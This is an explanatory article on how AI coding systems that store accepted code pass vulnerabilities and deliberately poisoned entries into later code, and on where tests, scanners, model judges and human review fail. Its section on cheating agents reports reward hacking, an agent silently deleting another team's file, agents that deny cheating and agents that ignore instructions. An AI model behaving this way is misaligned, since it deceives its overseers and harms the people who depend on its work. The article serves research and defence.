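# Learning loops in AI code generation: how stored AI-written code passes errors and poisoned examples into later code

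## How accepted code becomes material for later code

A large language model can write a working program from a description in plain English. In the simplest arrangement, a developer accepts or discards the program, and the next request starts from nothing. Some systems instead store code that a person or an automated process has approved, and give it to the model as an example when a similar task comes along. Such a system has a learning loop, a cycle in which it stores accepted AI-written code and uses it to produce later code. The model itself may stay the same, but the stored collection, or corpus, changes, and so does what the model reads before it writes.

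The generator is the part that writes code. It can be a language model alone or an agent, which is a program that lets a model work through a task in steps, running commands and reading the results. Each item in the corpus is called an entry, whether it holds one function or a whole folder of files.

### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a company lets customers download reports from its website. A developer asks the generator for a function that takes a file name from the customer's request and sends back the file of that name from the reports folder. In the first step of the loop, generation, the generator writes a few lines that join the folder's location to the requested name, open the file and return its contents.

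The next step is an acceptance check, which decides whether code is good enough to store. The check can be done by tests, a scanner that looks for known flaws, another model acting as judge, or a person. Here the function passes its tests by returning a report that exists and giving a clean error message for one that doesn't. In the third step, the system stores the function in the corpus, with a one-line description, as the company's template for file downloads.

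Some weeks later, a second developer wants customers to be able to download invoices. In the fourth step, retrieval, the system searches the corpus for entries that resemble the new request, finds the download function and copies it into the generator's prompt. In the fifth and last step, reuse, the generator writes a similar function for invoices. The new function passes the same sort of tests and also goes into the corpus, so the system will find two such functions instead of one for the next request about downloads.

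Neither function checks where the combined path leads. Most file systems read two dots as "the folder above", so a request with enough of them leaves the reports folder and reaches any file that the web service can read, including stored passwords. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never permitted. Security engineers call it path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The two tests were reasonable checks of what the developer had asked for, but neither included a hostile file name.

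The company is invented, but the function has a real counterpart. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced a short piece of file-serving code with this hole back to a snippet that someone posted in 2010 on GitHub, the most popular site for hosting software projects. A commenter warned about it in 2012. Another did so in 2014, but a third developer then tested the code and said it was safe. The same argument broke out again in 2018. By then the snippet had spread to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and it also turned up in programming courses. Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed 1,756 open-source projects that an attacker could exploit through it. They think the hole survived so long because developers test with a web browser or the command-line tool curl, both of which remove the upward steps from an address before sending it, so the dangerous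 request never arrives. An attacker uses a program that leaves the address unchanged. People did all of that copying by hand over more than a decade, whereas a learning loop automates it.

### Voyager

The best-known early loop of this kind comes from *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, writes a function for it and runs the function in the game. Game messages and error reports go back into the prompt for another try. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the player's current state and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the agent stores the function in its "skill library". After four unsuccessful rounds of writing, the agent turns to a different task.

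The library stores each function under a description written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. When a new task comes up, GPT-3.5 drafts a suggestion for solving it, and the system compares the draft with the stored descriptions and adds the five closest functions to GPT-4's prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to make the new function generic, because it will later serve as a building block for more complex ones. The system contains all five steps of the loop, and no person takes part in any of them.

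Wang and colleagues mention that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. A mistake like this keeps a good function out of the library. If the critic instead passed a bad function, later code could build on it as it would on any other. In Minecraft the harm would stay inside the game, but the design has since been used in software that people depend on.

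### How retrieval chooses

Retrieval means choosing the entries most similar to the current task and placing them in the generator's prompt. *Similar* can mean several things. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) distinguishes two common methods. Keyword methods such as BM25 rank entries by the words they share with the request. The other method uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in roughly the same direction. The system computes an embedding $q$ for the request and an embedding $d$ for each entry, and ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between them:

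$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The invoice request is (0.8, 0.6), the stored download function is (0.6, 0.8), and a stored function for resetting passwords is (−0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the download function and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the password function. The download function has the higher similarity, so it goes into the prompt.

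This calculation does not measure the quality of the code. In Voyager, the comparison uses only the code's description, so a download function with the path check and one without it get the same score if their descriptions are the same.

Once the entries are in the prompt, the generator uses them as worked examples. Through what researchers call in-context learning, language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt and continue it without any change to the model. Generating code from retrieved examples in this way is retrieval-augmented code generation.

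### The loop as an update rule

The cycle fits into two lines of notation. Let $C_t$ be the corpus at step $t$ and $x_t$ the task that arrives. Let $R_k(x_t,C_t)$ be the $k$ entries most similar to that task, $G$ the generator, and $a$ the acceptance check, which returns 1 for "store" and 0 for "discard". Then

$$y_t = G\big(x_t,\,R_k(x_t,C_t)\big)$$

$$C_{t+1}=\begin{cases}C_t\cup\{y_t\} & \text{if } a(y_t)=1\\ C_t & \text{if } a(y_t)=0\end{cases}$$

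The corpus at the next step is the current corpus plus the new entry, if that entry was accepted. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, uses nearly the same rule, in which the library gains the skill the agent wrote for the task, if it wrote one.

The corpus appears on both sides. New code depends on old entries through the first line and becomes an entry itself through the second, which makes the process a loop. The rule adds entries but never removes them. If the download function enters at step 1, it is still there at step 1,000, along with whatever the generator has modelled on it.

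How fast the corpus grows depends on $a$. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran this process on EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. The agent began with 100 stored records and retrieved four of them for each new question. The memory grew to 2,411 records when the researchers stored every result, but only to 1,012 when they stored just the results that matched the known correct answer. So well over half of the results stored in the first case would have failed the strict check. A company that doesn't already know the correct answers to its questions can't run this check.

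Actual systems often do more than add. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, lists ten operations, including merging two entries and pruning a stale one. Li calls a library with no filter and no pruning an "unfiltered append-only store". *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) uses a looser rule that covers these cases, in which the agent works through a batch of tasks and a second component then rewrites the whole set of skills based on what happened. The simple add-only rule is still the right starting point, because the other operations all modify a corpus that additions have filled.

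### What sits in the corpus

An entry can be a function, as in Voyager, or plainer example code, as in EHRAgent's stored snippets. For work on an existing project, the corpus is usually the project's entire codebase, as *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* describes. A learning loop can therefore form without anyone deciding to build one. Once a developer merges the generator's download function into the project, the generator can retrieve that function like any other code in the project.

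Agents can also use skills, which are reusable packages of code or instructions that they load for a kind of task. Li finds that the research literature uses the word for at least six different things, from executable functions to small adjustments of a model's weights. The skill file is the version that has caught on commercially. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description. Claude loads only the names and descriptions at the start and reads the rest of a skill when it looks relevant. This requires no embedding search, but the effect is much the same because the description determines what gets loaded. The format is now an open standard, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documents the same kind of folder for its coding agent Codex, along with a built-in tool for creating new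 skills.

People write many of these files, and a skill that a person wrote and nobody updates is just documentation. The loop forms when the agent writes the skill. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and says it hopes to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

Agent memory is a looser category that covers whatever an agent keeps from earlier work. *Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiveCoder, a system that makes several attempts at the same programming task. Between attempts it keeps notes on what worked, notes on what failed and the best complete version so far. When the task was to build a tool that hides text inside images, LiveCoder recorded that later attempts should not save as JPEG, because the compression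 destroys the message. The loop is confined to a single task.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a wider memory feature. GitHub (2026) describes the aim as "a cumulative knowledge base that grows with every use", and the feature has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Copilot mainly stores facts about a project rather than code. Each fact cites the lines of code that support it, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory* explains that Copilot checks those lines against the current version before relying on the fact. Memories also expire after 28 days, as GitHub (2026) announced when it opened the feature to paying customers. These are sensible precautions against stale information, but they would do little about the flaw in the download function, because a stored fact such as "file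 downloads go through this helper" would pass the check for as long as the helper exists.

The last form is a company's shared repository of reviewed prompts and outputs. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (Dhingra, Menon and Antony, 2026) describes a large Australian wholesale distributor that was rebuilding more than 250 links between its computer systems. Its developers used Copilot to draft the technical specification for each link. They kept their prompts under version control, reviewed changes to them like code changes, and stored each prompt with representative outputs. The prompt included approved specifications from earlier links as models of structure and tone. These outputs are documents rather than programs, and the study does not establish that Copilot's own drafts later served as models. But the finished drafts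 became the official specifications, so a team choosing its next set of approved examples would naturally come across them.

### Why people build these loops

Systems store accepted code mainly because a generator without a store keeps redoing its own work. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that has fixed the same type of error a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. Repeating this work takes time and money. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the cost of an attempt fell by up to 54 per cent between the first and the fourth, partly because LiveCoder could often reuse an earlier solution outright.

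A store of code can also help an agent do more. Wang and colleagues put Voyager into a fresh Minecraft world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, Voyager completed them in 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without it, Voyager needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of the attempts. Three trials per task is a small sample, and a game with instant feedback is a favorable setting. Jiang and colleagues cite a broader benchmark in which skills that agents wrote for themselves slightly lowered success rates.

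Loops are also convenient because anyone can add a file to a folder, while retraining a model is expensive and usually impossible for customers who reach it through a company's servers. A shared store also spreads improvements. Once somebody at the Australian distributor found wording that stopped the model from cutting long tables short, every later specification benefited through the shared repository. The repository would probably spread bad wording in the same way. Interest in loops has grown quickly. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, 2 are from 2023, 19 are from 2025 and 103 are from the first five months of 2026.

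### Calling, copying and training

Stored code can influence later code by three routes, and discussions of AI-written software often run them together.

A program can call a stored entry unchanged, which Wu and colleagues call the REUSE-path. If the invoice page calls the company's download function by name, the hole in that function still exists in only one place. Whoever repairs the function repairs the invoice page too, and a search for the function's name finds everything that uses it.

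The generator can also read a stored entry and write something new along the same lines, which Wu and colleagues call the CREATE-path. The invoice function was written this way. It has its own name and its own copy of the flaw, so repairing the original doesn't fix it, and a blocklist containing the original's name will miss it. Most of what is distinctive about learning loops happens on this path. Code can also be both run and imitated. Voyager's new functions call old ones as well as imitating them, and Anthropic notes that an agent may either run a script in a skill folder directly or read it as reference material.

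Training on stored code, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model can then reproduce a pattern with no example in the prompt, and deleting the code from the corpus afterwards does not change the trained model. Akhoundali and colleagues saw what looks like the result of this when they asked popular chatbots of the time, including GPT-3.5, for a simple file server. Of 80 programs, 76 had the path traversal vulnerability. When the request asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 still had it. The prompts did not include the 2010 snippet, so the chatbots had presumably learned it from its many public copies.

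### Accident and poisoning

Nobody in the example so far has meant any harm. The developer forgot to ask for a path check, the generator left it out, and the tests did not cover it. If such a mistake is stored in an agent's memory, the agent can retrieve the flawed record, repeat the flaw, and store the result where it can be retrieved for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

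Poisoning means deliberately planting or altering an entry so that later code is harmful or vulnerable. The attacker might publish the entry in a public collection of skills that the company uses, without needing access to the generator or the company's requests. Not everyone reserves the term for deliberate acts. Akhoundali and colleagues write that copies of the file-serving snippet "seem to have poisoned" several language models, although by their own account it spread through carelessness and misplaced confidence. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code-writing models, distinguishes deliberate poisoning from accidental contamination. It contrasts an experiment in which researchers planted malicious examples in training data with an audit that found 19,944 outdated file versions with known vulnerabilities in a training collection. The experiment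 shows what sabotage can do under test conditions, while the audit shows only that the collection contained ordinary bad code that models could learn from.

Knowing whether a flaw is accidental or planted helps predict where it will appear and how often it will be retrieved. Accidental flaws appear wherever developers and generators make mistakes, and they are retrieved as often as their descriptions happen to match a request. An attacker can write the description to match as many requests as possible, or one particular kind, and can design the code so that it passes the acceptance check and is likely to be copied. The distinction helps much less when someone is examining a single entry, because a careless developer and a patient attacker could submit identical download functions, and only a record of where the code came from would tell them apart.

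## What acceptance checks let through

An acceptance check works as a classifier, which means that it sorts code into two groups, *store* and *discard*. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance puts bad code into the corpus, as happened with the download function. A false rejection throws good code away, as happened when Voyager's critic overlooked the spider string. Each mistake has its own rate:

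$$\alpha=P(\text{store}\mid\text{bad}),\qquad \beta=P(\text{discard}\mid\text{good})$$

Suppose a generator writes 100 functions, 60 good and 40 bad. If the check accepts 30% of bad functions (α = 0.3) and rejects 20% of good ones (β = 0.2), 48 good functions and 12 bad ones pass and enter the corpus. A fifth of the stored functions are then bad.

In a learning loop, a false rejection means the generator has to write the function again, but after a false acceptance, the bad function can appear in the prompt for any similar task from then on. Both error rates depend on what counts as a bad function. The company's two tests for the download function would catch most functions that fail to return a report, but almost none that return files they shouldn't.

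### Automated tests

A test runs the code on inputs chosen in advance and compares the results with the expected ones, so it doesn't check how the code behaves on other inputs. Several benchmarks score the same code separately on whether it works and whether it is secure, to measure how much insecure code passes such tests.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to rewrite it from a description, and ran hidden tests of function and security. The agent that passed the functional tests most often, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, passed them on 57.0 per cent of tasks and passed both sets on 11.8 per cent. About four in five of its working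 solutions were therefore vulnerable.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does dummy work so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answers, but an attacker who timed the responses could find out which usernames exist.

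Newer agents do better on these tasks. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports a rerun by the security company Endor Labs in which Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2 per cent of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 37.4 per cent. Of its 156 patches (sets of changes to existing code) that passed every functional test, 67 were secure, or 42.9 per cent. That share was 41.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 30 per cent for the two models' predecessors. Haynes compares merging whatever passes the functional tests to flipping a coin.

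*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and gives a lower figure. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages, with security tests that replay an actual attack on the running program. Six agents wrote working code for between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the tasks, but none of them wrote code that was both working and secure for more than 25.1 per cent. In one task, an agent called Kimi-K3 had to build a component that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote its own tests, fixed a bug they exposed and ended with 33 checks. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make the program create objects of the uploader's choosing.

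Both benchmarks use only places where programmers have already made a security mistake, so they overstate how often ordinary code is vulnerable. They are still a fair measure of what functional tests miss when code is vulnerable. Adding security tests to the check would lower α, though not to zero. As *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out, security tests can prove that a vulnerability exists, but they cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. Some of the 67 "secure" patches may therefore have other vulnerabilities.

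Tests also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks. OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that require details the task never mentions, and others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Many people have examined these public benchmarks, while a company's own tests have usually had less scrutiny.

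### Static scanners

A static scanner searches source code for known kinds of mistakes without running the program. It could trace the file name in the download function from the customer's request to the line that opens the file, and report that nothing checks the name along the way. Scanners complement tests well because nobody has to think of a hostile file name first.

A scanner can't check code against a rule that the code doesn't contain. For example, it can't tell whether one customer may download another customer's invoice, because that depends on the company's policy. Code generators have trouble with such rules too. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' results, 34.3 per cent of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both working and secure, compared with 0.7 per cent of attempts at tasks about withholding private information. In the memory-safety tasks, the missing check belongs right beside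 the risky line. The specification for the privacy tasks never listed what was private, and a scanner would have had no more information about that than the agents did.

Scanners also give false alarms. For this reason, *SecureVibeBench* (2025), another benchmark of agent-written code, labels code "suspicious" rather than "vulnerable" when its scanner finds a new security risk. A loop that discards everything a scanner flags will lose good code, but ignoring the warnings makes the scan pointless. Checks that look only at the code's text can also be easy to pass. Security experts who reviewed the existing tests for the vulnerabilities in Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark found that many inspected the source text, and that a solution could sometimes pass just by including the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

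### A model as judge

A language model acting as judge can compare the code with the request, so it can assess requirements that are hard to turn into a test. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, tested this on 43 development tasks from a large company's existing software. They broke the tasks into 750 acceptance criteria, had experts review them, and had a model decide whether each agent's code met each one, citing the relevant lines. The model's decisions matched the experts' consensus 95.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers submitted functions that had the expected names but nothing inside, the model gave no full credit and only three partial credits.

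This is good evidence that a model can apply a careful checklist. But the experts had to approve the checklist first, and under the protocol the judge could not add its own requirements. If nobody had written down that a download must stay inside the reports folder, the judge would have had to pass the download function.

A judge with more freedom could notice the omission, unless it tends to overlook the same things as the generator. This is the problem of correlated error. The share of all code that is flawed and still gets stored is

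$$P(\text{flawed and stored})=P(\text{flawed})\times P(\text{judge misses it}\mid\text{flawed})$$

The second factor is the share of this generator's flawed functions that the judge misses, but a judge's advertised accuracy usually comes from tests on other code. If 20 per cent of the generator's functions have a flaw and the judge misses a tenth of those, 2 per cent of all its functions enter the corpus with a flaw. If the judge runs on the same model and misses six in ten because it has the same gap in its knowledge, 12 per cent do. Running that judge twice would help little, because the gap would still be there the second time.

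Wu, Ge and colleagues' results suggest that different models tend to fail on the same tasks. Each of the six agents produced working, secure code for between 16.4 and 25.1 per cent of tasks. If their failures were unrelated, multiplying the failure rates would give the share of tasks on which all six fail, between 18 and 34 per cent, or roughly 80 to 154 tasks. In fact, all six failed on 252. Some tasks are harder for every model, but a company relying on a second model to catch what the first one missed still gets less protection than it would if failures were unrelated. Using a different model can still help, since at least one of the six succeeded on 198 tasks, while the best single model succeeded on 113.

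These numbers come from models writing code, however, and reviewing is a different task. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, so the model evidently had security knowledge that it did not apply without the reminder. A judge instructed to look for vulnerabilities could draw on that knowledge even if it runs on the same model. It would probably still miss much of what remained insecure after the reminder.

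Tests that an agent writes for its own code can have the same problem. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared how agents work and found that the insecure agent was less likely to plan for unstated security requirements, implement them or test them. If an agent overlooks hostile file names, for example, it will neither handle them in the function nor test for them.

### Human review

A human reviewer can bring in knowledge that isn't in the code or the request, such as how the rest of the project works and what its users need. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had untidy code,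 while others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

That figure allows for the reviewers' considerable inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 per cent. If the original decisions were right, the reviewers' β was about 32 per cent. The agents also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The newest agent dates from late 2025, so current ones may well do better.

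The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. In Liu and colleagues' tasks from company software, the median change was 1,465 lines across 15 files. Few people can read a change that long as carefully as a 17-line patch, and an agent can produce another while they try. Haynes reports that generating Fable 5.1's patches cost $672. Reading the 156 that passed the functional tests would cost about $7,800, assuming an engineer spends half an hour on each at $100 an hour. The half hour is a guess, and Endor Labs sells tools for this problem. But even at five minutes each, reading the patches would cost about twice as much as generating them, and the gap grows as generation gets cheaper.

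People often accept AI-written code without reading it. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) describes "vibe coding" as accepting code mainly because it appears to work when run. This is a functional test on whatever inputs the person happened to try.

Reading code didn't reliably protect people even when there was much less of it to read. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Some used a chat assistant that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. These developers were more likely to include insecure code in their answers than those who used a simpler completion tool or no assistant. The assistants of that time were primitive by present standards, but developers probably still trust plausible suggestions.

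### Agents that cheat

Besides making honest mistakes, an agent can satisfy the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. This can make α much worse than past experience suggests. A test suite might catch most ordinary mistakes and still pass nearly every cheat, because the agent chose the cheat to pass the tests. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that model judges and human inspection can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking.

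How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have accepted the result.

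These rates include code that no one would store, so they don't measure the share of bad entries a model would add to a corpus. An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is closer to a learning loop. Agents worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent also cheated.

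Asking the agent whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models Britain's AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Even specialists can miss when an agent passes a check by copying or recalling a known answer. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that agents often looked through a project's past versions despite explicit instructions not to. In June 2026 the company found that some of its newer scores were also too high. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, explains that agents had used answers left in their workspace or recalled the published fix from memory, and that the earlier checks had not caught this. Code copied from a published fix may be good and harmless to store, but the pass gives little information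 about what the agent will write when there is no published fix to copy.

### Code that was safe where it started

An acceptance check can also correctly approve code that becomes unsafe when it is reused elsewhere. Suppose the company first wrote the download function for an internal page where staff pick a report from a fixed menu, and the server accepts only names on that menu. The missing path check does no harm there, and a careful reviewer could reasonably approve the function. It becomes a vulnerability when the generator adapts the function for the public website, where customers can send any name.

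The acceptance check $a(y_t)$ in the update rule takes only the code as input. Whether code is safe also depends on the task and the surroundings, so $a(y_t,x_t)$ would be more accurate. The corpus stores the code and the fact that it passed, but usually not the conditions that made it acceptable, such as the menu. Retrieval then offers the code for a different task.

Some assumptions in code cause no error until someone changes the code. In an example from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, the model sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so tests of the output pass. If someone later changes where the function sends its text,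 the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the old one. The project's maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch. In a corpus, the patch would look like a working example of how to print a warning.

### Why imperfect checks are still useful

None of this makes checks pointless. Bayes' rule gives the ratio of good to bad entries after checking:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{stored})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

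With the earlier numbers, the ratio of good to bad entries starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The check multiplies it by 0.8/0.3, about 2.7, to give 4 good entries for every bad one. The average improves whenever the check passes a larger share of good code than of bad code, which is an easy condition to meet. Xiong and colleagues found that agents that stored results selectively did better than agents that stored everything.

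A check that works well for catching functional errors can do nothing for security. If secure and insecure code are equally likely to pass the functional tests, the formula's multiplier for security is 1, and insecure code makes up the same share of the stored code as of the code that was tested. A second check multiplies the ratio again if its errors are independent of the first one's. Another check as good as the one in the example would raise the ratio from 4 to almost 11, but the ratio would stay at 4 if both checks made all the same mistakes.

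A check can also help repair the code it rejects. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, a system that attacks an agent's patch before accepting it. If an attack works, FALCON sends the evidence back to the agent for repair, for up to five rounds. This raised the share of secure solutions on SusVibes for every reported combination of agent and model and left functionality largely intact, even though the attacker ran on the same model as the agent. The improvement seems to come from running the attack, since a successful attack is hard to dismiss, whereas a judge that only gives an opinion on whether code looks safe can repeat the generator's mistake.

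Better average quality doesn't limit the damage from a single bad entry, because retrieval doesn't pick entries evenly. The 12 bad functions in the example make up a fifth of the corpus, but if one of them resembles a common request, the system might give it to the generator hundreds of times and never use many of the good ones.

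## Why a generator copies the code it is shown

Generators mostly imitate the examples in their prompts, including their flaws. If a generator corrected a flawed entry each time the system retrieved it, the entry would do little harm, even after hundreds of retrievals.

### Continuing the pattern

A language model writes a program in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, based on the prompt and on what it has written so far. For a task $x$, a retrieved entry $e$ and a program $y$ of $n$ tokens,

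$$P(y\mid x,e)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x,e)$$

The entry appears in every factor, so it can affect every token and therefore the function's name, the library it uses and the order of its steps. In public code, a file tends to use the same names and libraries as the files around it. Matching the surrounding code therefore helps a model predict well, so training encourages it. Most developers also want new code to match the old code.

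The formula doesn't mark which parts of the entry are worth copying. The flaw in the download function is a missing path check, so there is no faulty line to notice. To write a safe invoice version, the generator has to add that check where the example has nothing. Its training may well have covered path traversal, but the example makes the unsafe version the more obvious continuation.

### The copy rate

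The copy rate is the chance that a generator reproduces a given flaw once an entry containing it is in the prompt. Some of the new code would have had the flaw anyway, so the copy rate $c$ needs a baseline $b$ for comparison:

$$c=P(\text{flaw in new code}\mid\text{flawed entry in prompt}),\qquad b=P(\text{flaw in new code}\mid\text{no such entry in prompt})$$

If 30 of 100 functions have the flaw without the example and 70 have it with the example, the copy rate is 70 per cent, and the example accounts for 40 percentage points of it. A bad example matters most for a generator that usually gets the task right. The older chatbots that Akhoundali and colleagues tested left the path traversal hole in nearly every file server without seeing an example, so a bad example could hardly have made them worse.

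How often a generator copies flawed code depends on the model, the flaw, the task and the instructions, so a rate measured in one experiment may not apply to another system.

### Early experiments

In 2021, OpenAI researchers tested how buggy examples affect Codex, an early family of code-writing models that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. They gave the models 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. The three solutions were all correct in one version, while in the other each had a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

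Codex seems to have continued the general quality of the code it was shown, as a model trained to predict the next token might, since careless code often follows careless code. It was not simply copying a wrong answer, because the examples solved different problems. The researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs had merely confused the models, because public code is full of similar mistakes.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. In one example, the function tracks a bank balance and reports whether it ever drops below zero. The researchers changed a plus to a minus in the first half, so that the function subtracted deposits, and asked the model to write the rest. Across 1,896 cases of this kind, CodeGen-2B passed the tests 54.9 per cent of the time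 when the first half was correct and 3.1 per cent when it had a bug. With no first half, it passed 9.3 per cent of the time, more often than with the buggy one.

This test was harsh because the model could add lines but not change the ones it was given. The failure was also slightly different from copying. Dinh and colleagues found that in 90 per cent of cases the model didn't react to the bug and carried on as if the first half were correct. A current agent can edit the faulty line, but only if it detects the bug.

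### Copying and remembering

A generator can also reproduce a bug it memorized in training. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the buggy line and compared the line it wrote next with the original bug and the later fix. On average, the models' lines were closer to the bug about as often as to the fix.

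The paper reports that 44.44 per cent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug. That figure looks too high, because the results for individual models average about 37 per cent, ranging from 15.00 per cent for Gemma-7B to 82.61 per cent for GPT-4o. The buggy line was not in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues attribute the exact matches to memorised training data. A second test partly supports this explanation. It used newer bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen, and the share for GPT-4o fell to about 21 per cent. However, the two collections contain different kinds of program, and some matches may come from models making the same natural mistake as the original programmer.

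In a learning loop, remembered bugs count toward the baseline $b$, because they can appear whatever the corpus contains. An experiment can isolate copying by changing only the example, since the model's memory of the task is the same in both versions. The Codex experiment did this, but Guo and colleagues' experiment did not.

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that defective code can lead coding tools to produce more defects even when it is commented out. Programmers often turn old code into a comment, which the computer ignores, instead of deleting it. The researchers removed a defective passage from each of 1,000 Python files, put it back nearby as a comment, and had the coding tools Copilot and Cursor fill the gap. The tools produced more defects than they did with no such comment or with a random piece of commented-out code. This happened even when the researchers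 deleted half of the defective passage, so the tools were completing the pattern as well as copying it. Labelling the passage as vulnerable had little effect, and telling the tools to ignore it reduced defects by at most 21.84 per cent.

The models in that experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the commented-out code that led them into errors is common. Huang and colleagues found it in 84.62 per cent of 6,403 popular Python projects. Code outside the current file may also influence a tool. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) examines editors that suggest a programmer's next change and shows that insecure code in the recent edit history can carry over into the suggestions.

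### Current agents in flawed projects

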